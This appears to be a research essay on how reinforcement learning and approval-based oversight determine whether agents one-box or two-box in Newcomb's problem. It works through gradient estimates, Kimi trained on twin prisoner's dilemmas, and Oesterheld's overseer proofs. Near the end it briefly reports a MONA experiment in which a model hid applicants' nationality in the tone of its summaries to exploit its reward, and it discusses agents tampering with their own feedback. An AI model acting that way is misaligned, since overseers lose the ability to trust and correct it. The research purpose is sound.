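Policy-gradient methods, which are widely used to train language models, adjust the policy directly in whichever direction appears to increase average reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* leaves them for future work, but the simplest one's behavior is easy to calculate for prizes of 10 and 5. Average reward is 5 + 5p, so its true slope is +5 and the agent should raise p.

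The standard estimator, REINFORCE, multiplies the reward for the sampled action by the derivative of the logarithm of that action's probability. With respect to p, this derivative is 1/p for one-boxing and −1/(1 − p) for two-boxing. The average estimate is therefore

p × (1/p) × 10p + (1 − p) × (−1/(1 − p)) × (10p + 5) = −5.

The estimate has the wrong sign at every p because it omits the predictor's response to p, which contributes +10 to the true slope. More data only makes the estimate of −5 more precise. On average, the learner keeps lowering p until it two-boxes.

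A commenter on the 2026 research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes the same drift in a similar version of the problem. Another commenter asks whether adding random noise to the program's internal settings would help. If each run then had a different p and the predictor responded to it, one-boxing could correlate with higher rewards across runs, and training might reinforce one-boxing. This works the same way as mixing records from different policies.

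Researchers study the missing effect more generally in performative reinforcement learning, a framework that Debmalya Mandal and colleagues proposed in 2023 for environments that change when an agent deploys a new policy. A common method, repeated retraining, deploys a policy, finds the best policy for the resulting environment, deploys that one, and repeats. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is best in the environment resulting from any p, so the method reaches p = 0 after one retraining and stays there. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), existing work aims at such stable policies, which are suboptimal. The paper instead looks for the policy that earns the most in the environment it creates, which would be p = 1 in Newcomb's problem.

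*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers programs that draw a policy at random at the start of each episode and assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn. This assumption excludes the earlier case of a predictor who responds only to the average of two settings.

### An agent that already knows how the predictor works

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of choice for agents that cannot assign sensible probabilities to every possibility. Such an agent considers a set of possible environments and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward.

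In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. A predictor of accuracy α knows the agent's probability p of one-boxing and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). A perfect predictor predicts one-boxing with probability p, while one with α = 0.5 guesses at random. If the agent raises p from 0 to 1, it loses the $1 but raises the expected content of the opaque box by $10 × (2α − 1), so one-boxing is better if α is above 0.55. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the simulated agent chose the best policy at the accuracies tested.

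The agent did not learn to do this. Aryal and colleagues gave it the rewards and the predictor's accuracy, and it calculated the expected reward of each policy on a list. Considering the worst case made no difference because the agent already knew which environment it was in, so an ordinary expected-reward maximizer with the same information and policies would have chosen the same p. The agent does learn in some of the paper's other experiments, but those are choices between uncertain payoffs with no predictor.

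### What language models say and what their training rewards

Language models can give opinions about Newcomb's problem as well as act in situations like it. DTBench, a set of questions that Oesterheld and others first published in 2024, tests their knowledge separately from their attitudes. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 about attitudes, such as whether the model favours one-boxing. Random guessing would score 40% on the knowledge questions.

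More capable language models tend to favour EDT over CDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and credits Oesterheld and co-authors with first establishing the trend. The finding is about the models' answers and does not show that their training rewarded one-boxing.

Kundu and colleagues also had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar its co-player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its decisions, but never cooperated at 100% similarity.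 Most models gave their own payoff as an important reason, and as similarity rose they more often cited the idea that similar players will choose alike. The models made these choices from a description of the game, without further training on its payoffs.

In the Kimi note, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. In the basic version, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. If the model cooperates with probability p and its copy independently does the same, cooperating earns 2p − 1 on average and defecting earns 2p. The model's overall average is p, which is highest when it always cooperates. But at any given p, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, just as two-boxing earns a fixed bonus.

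For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and scored each against the others. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and weakened those that scored below it. If 90% of answers cooperate, cooperating answers average 0.8 and defecting answers 1.8, so training favours defection. Subtracting the group average shifts both scores equally, so it does not change the direction of training.

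A preference for defecting does not by itself identify the model's decision theory. According to the note, EDT's recommendation depends on what the model knows about p. If the model considers all values of p equally likely, cooperating raises the expected chance that its copy cooperates to 2/3, and defecting lowers it to 1/3. Cooperating is then worth 1/3 and defecting 2/3, so EDT also recommends defecting. If the model is certain that it and its copy will act alike, EDT recommends cooperating.

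The training also made Kimi 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory, across 1,000 samples. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed in the opposite direction. The note presents this as a demonstration that the effect is possible, in a simple setting designed to make it easy to observe. It doesn't estimate how large the effect is in commercial training.

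Kimi's stated views also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether cooperating with a copy is irrational, it answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 after training. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, where many users favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never answered yes before or after training. One commenter argues that models don't have a single preference among decision theories and often give the answer they expect the user to want.

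Changing the reward can remove the pressure to defect. If each copy receives the sum of both players' points, cooperating adds 1 to that sum whatever the other copy does, so the same training method favours cooperation. Meyer and colleagues found that their robots learned to leave the leaks alone when each received only its own payoff, and to repair them when each received the two payoffs combined.

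## What if an overseer decides the reward?

In the training experiments above, a fixed rule determines the reward from the payoffs. Often, though, a person or another program has to judge how well an agent has done. In Newcomb's problem, that judge also has to take a position on the problem, because one-boxing looks either $799,000 better than two-boxing or $1,000 worse. Oesterheld discusses this situation in his paper on approval-directed agency. He submitted it on 17 January 2018 to the philosophy journal *Synthese*, which published it in 2019. The submission came eight days after the date of his note on learning from past payoffs and four weeks before the post.

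He asks how somebody could build an artificial agent that follows a given decision theory, leaving aside which theory it should follow. He expects this question to become practical in the longer term, because successful software usually exists in many copies, and a program that has to deal with its own copies faces a situation much like Newcomb's problem.

### Working for approval

An approval-directed agent takes whichever action it expects an overseer to score highest. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the design in December 2014 in an essay that Oesterheld cites as *Model-free decisions*. Arbital has a copy titled *Approval directed agents*. In it, a program called Arthur estimates how a human called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves that Hugh would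 think good, which may not be the best ones. But Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur predicts his ratings, and it can predict what he would say after thinking about each move for far longer than he really could.

Christiano sees an advantage in approval-directed agents because their designers need not settle hard questions in advance. An AI with a fixed goal might never correct a bad choice of decision theory, but an approval-directed agent does what its overseer approves of when a difficult case arises, so the overseer can still change his mind.

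An agent's choice can depend on how the overseer scales the ratings, as another of Christiano's examples shows. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and it believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the better option a 1 and every other option a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Hugh can rate options by how good or bad their outcomes are, giving a very low rating to driving onto a bridge that collapses. Oesterheld assumes ratings of this kind. His overseer estimates the value of a utility function that represents what the system's designer wants from the world, and gives the agent that estimate as its reward.

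### Two decision theories in one system

Oesterheld describes the situation with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Part of the world's history influences the agent's action. In Newcomb's problem, this might be the state of the agent that the predictor examined. The action influences later events, such as how much money the agent takes home. The overseer knows everything the agent knows, sees the action, and perhaps sees something of the world. He may also have private information about how to calculate the reward, such as human values that nobody can express in a form the agent can use.

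In such a graph, learning that an agent took an action differs from intervening to set the action. Someone who learns that the agent took one box can reason backwards along the arrows to the causes of that choice, and from there to the predictor and the box. An intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(a), sets the action from outside and cuts the arrows leading into it, so the action no longer carries information about its past. With the 90% predictor, the probability of a full box is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. If the probability was 0.5 beforehand, it stays at 0.5 under either intervention.

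EDT uses the ordinary conditional expectation and CDT the one with do(a). The choice between them arises twice, because the agent has to predict its reward R and the overseer has to estimate the designer's utility U:

| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses a to maximize | E[R given a] | E[R given do(a)] |
| Overseer sets R equal to | E[U given a, o, e] | E[U given do(a), o, e] |

Here o is what the overseer has observed of the world and e is his private information.

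Like any two-boxer, an overseer who believes in CDT thinks the ordinary conditional expectation is an accurate forecast but objects to choosing actions by it. The agent, however, will choose its action by whatever formula he uses for the reward. He therefore has to either use the formula with do(a) and report an estimate he thinks is inaccurate, or use the conditional expectation and let the agent weigh its options in a way he thinks is wrong. Oesterheld supposes that he may care more about the agent's choice than about the accuracy of his estimate, and so says that an overseer "uses CDT" if he calculates rewards with do(a).

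### Whose theory decides?

Suppose the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent made. He then doesn't need a decision theory to estimate it. If the agent has $1,000,000, the score is 1,000,000 whether the overseer favours EDT or CDT. The agent knows this, so it tries to maximize the money, using its own decision theory. An agent that follows EDT takes one box, and one that follows CDT takes both.

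In the version where somebody covertly invests the money, the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. If he thinks the box was as likely to be full as empty before he learned of the choice, he gives these scores:

| Overseer's theory | Score for one box | Score for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 |

The agent's action directly causes its score, so the agent no longer faces Newcomb's problem as far as the score is concerned. If the overseer scores by EDT, even an agent that follows CDT takes one box, because doing so causes a score of 900,000. Even an agent that follows EDT takes both boxes if the overseer scores by CDT, because that adds 1,000 to its score, though it expects two-boxing to leave the designer far poorer.

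Oesterheld works through all eight combinations of agent, overseer and evidence. The last two columns give the theory that describes the behavior of the whole system:

| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer sees the payoff | Overseer sees only the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | EDT | CDT | EDT |
| CDT | CDT | CDT | CDT |
| EDT | EDT | EDT | EDT |
| EDT | CDT | EDT | CDT |

Judging by a comment that Oesterheld cites, Christiano thought it crucial that the overseer look only at the action. Christiano had also said in 2014, without proof, that the overseer's decision theory would then prevail.

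### The proof

Oesterheld's derivations rely on the law of total expectation. Under this law, your present estimate of a quantity equals the average of the estimates you might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely you are to reach each one. A one-boxer who expects $900,000 will soon learn whether she has $1,000,000 or nothing. Weighted at 90% and 10%, these outcomes average $900,000. New evidence will probably change her estimate, but she cannot expect it to change in a particular direction.

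Take an agent that follows CDT and an overseer who follows EDT and sees the payoff. The agent's expected reward is

E[R given do(a)] = Σ P(o, e given do(a)) × E[U given a, o, e].

The sum runs over everything the overseer might observe or privately know. Once he has seen the payoff, the action tells him nothing more about U, whether he treats it as evidence or as an intervention. The a in the last term can therefore become do(a):

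= Σ P(o, e given do(a)) × E[U given do(a), o, e].

This is an average of possible later estimates, so by the law of total expectation it equals E[U given do(a)], the quantity CDT maximizes. The law holds because an intervention also yields an ordinary probability distribution.

The middle step requires the action to be uninformative in both senses, and Oesterheld points out that neither implies the other. For example, if the predictor were right 50.05% of the time, both choices would have a conditional expectation of $500,500. Learning the choice would not change the estimate, even though taking both boxes would still add $1,000.

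For an overseer who sees only the action, take the opposite pairing, an agent that follows EDT and an overseer who follows CDT. The agent's expected reward is

E[R given a] = Σ P(e given a) × E[U given do(a), e].

The overseer's private information is independent of the action, so P(e given a) is the same as P(e given do(a)). Substituting it gives

= Σ P(e given do(a)) × E[U given do(a), e] = E[U given do(a)].

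The agent thus maximizes utility according to CDT, the overseer's theory. An agent that follows CDT does the same, because only the action and the independent information affect the score, so setting the action and learning of it have the same implications for the reward.

The independence assumption rules out an overseer who has looked into the opaque box. If such an overseer still scores by CDT, he gives 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,001,000 for two-boxing when the box is full, and 0 and 1,000 when it is empty. An agent that follows EDT and cannot see into the box expects a far higher score from one-boxing, so it takes one box. The agent's decision theory therefore determines the choice again once the overseer has looked into the box, even if he never sees the agent's payoff.

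### Scoring before the outcome is known

Designers who want to leave questions of decision theory to the overseer must therefore make sure he assigns the reward before he observes anything new about the world. If they want him to consider both the action and the world, Oesterheld advises them to give the agent and the overseer the same decision theory.

Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a later essay by Christiano, presents the builders' freedom from committing to a particular decision theory as a strength of the design. If their best current theory has plainly repugnant consequences, the overseer will disapprove of acting on it. Under Oesterheld's result, that disapproval can override the theory only if the overseer scores actions alone, because the agent's own decision theory matters again if he scores by results.

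Scoring early makes the reward less accurate, which may slow down learning. Suppose the overseer believes the predictor is right 90% of the time when in fact she guesses at random. He will keep giving one-boxing 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000, although two-boxing earns $1,000 more on average. Observed payoffs would eventually reveal the error, but if he scores only the action, he will repeat it indefinitely. Christiano argues that the overseer at least does not need to know how things will turn out. To get an AI to pick the box that probably contains a diamond, he only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it given what the AI knows. This may still be hard if the AI knows a lot.

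A real overseer may learn something from the action and something from the world. Oesterheld hopes that the two extremes will help to explain such mixtures, but he does not analyse them. In an invented mixture, the overseer sees the money with probability s and otherwise judges by the action. If the agent follows EDT and the overseer CDT, the expected score for one-boxing exceeds that for two-boxing by

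s × 799,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000.

This is positive when s is above 0.125%, or one decision in 800. With the theories swapped, the difference is (1 − s) × 799,000 − s × 1,000, which is positive when s is below 99.875%. With these prizes, the agent therefore one-boxes for nearly every value of s if either it or the overseer is an evidentialist. A designer who wanted a causal overseer to control an evidential agent would have to hide the outcomes from the overseer almost every time.

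Engineers have other reasons to reward actions instead of outcomes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues want to stop agents from interfering with their own feedback (*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, 2020). Their agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and learns from a supervisor's rating of the other. If an action inflates every rating by the same amount, the agent doesn't learn to favor that action as a result, because carrying it out doesn't make it more likely to be the one rated.

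Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train agents to maximize only the immediate reward for each step, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. This removes the incentive to exploit flaws in the reward through plans that span several steps. When they based approval on simulated outcomes instead, one such exploit returned, in which a model that was supposed to remove applicants' nationality from loan applications hid it in the tone of its summaries. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced perfect approval with a learned approximation in a small grid world. The best run showed no such exploits, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, while the original trained for about a million, so too little training may explain most of the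 gap. None of these three papers deals with Newcomb's problem.

### What the model leaves out

The *Synthese* paper covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world and is known to follow either EDT or CDT. Oesterheld does not ask how the agent acquired the model, and he leaves it to later research to determine which theory, if any, existing algorithms follow. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* addresses part of that question. The derivations also assume that both theories calculate some form of expected utility, since the law of total expectation would not otherwise apply.

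The exclusion of purely logical dependence is more awkward, because copies of programs are Oesterheld's main reason for expecting AI to meet problems like Newcomb's. If an agent doesn't know its own source code, the shared code is an ordinary common cause of its choice and its copy's choice, and the graph can represent it. If the agent does know the code, that common cause is no longer uncertain, but the two choices are still linked because they result from the same calculation. Standard causal graphs can't represent this link. Oesterheld suggests adding the output of the shared calculation as a further cause, which lets his proofs carry over directly. Another option is to add non-causal links, which would require reworking the proofs, though he expects the results to hold.

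Oesterheld's earlier note on the law of effect and the *Synthese* paper differ most in where the agent's decision theory comes from. In the note, it comes from the averages of past payoffs, while in the paper, the designer builds it into the agent and the overseer can override it. If the learner from the note had an overseer and a predictor who foresees its actions, it would behave like the EDT agent in the table. It would learn to take one box from observed payoffs, but it would learn to take both from the scores of a causal overseer who sees only the action, because those scores would average 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both.

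The overseer cannot prevent the drift towards two-boxing if the agent randomizes, the predictor responds only to the probability p of one-boxing, and the overseer scores the sampled action. He knows everything the agent knows, including p, so he learns nothing about the box from the result of the draw. Under either theory, he scores two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing. But Oesterheld allows the single decision in his model to be the choice of a policy, which here means the choice of p. An evidential overseer scores this choice at 1,000 + 999,000p, so the agent does best by setting p to 1. A causal overseer holds the content of the box fixed and subtracts 1,000p, the amount the agent can expect to lose by sometimes one-boxing, so the agent does best by setting p to 0.
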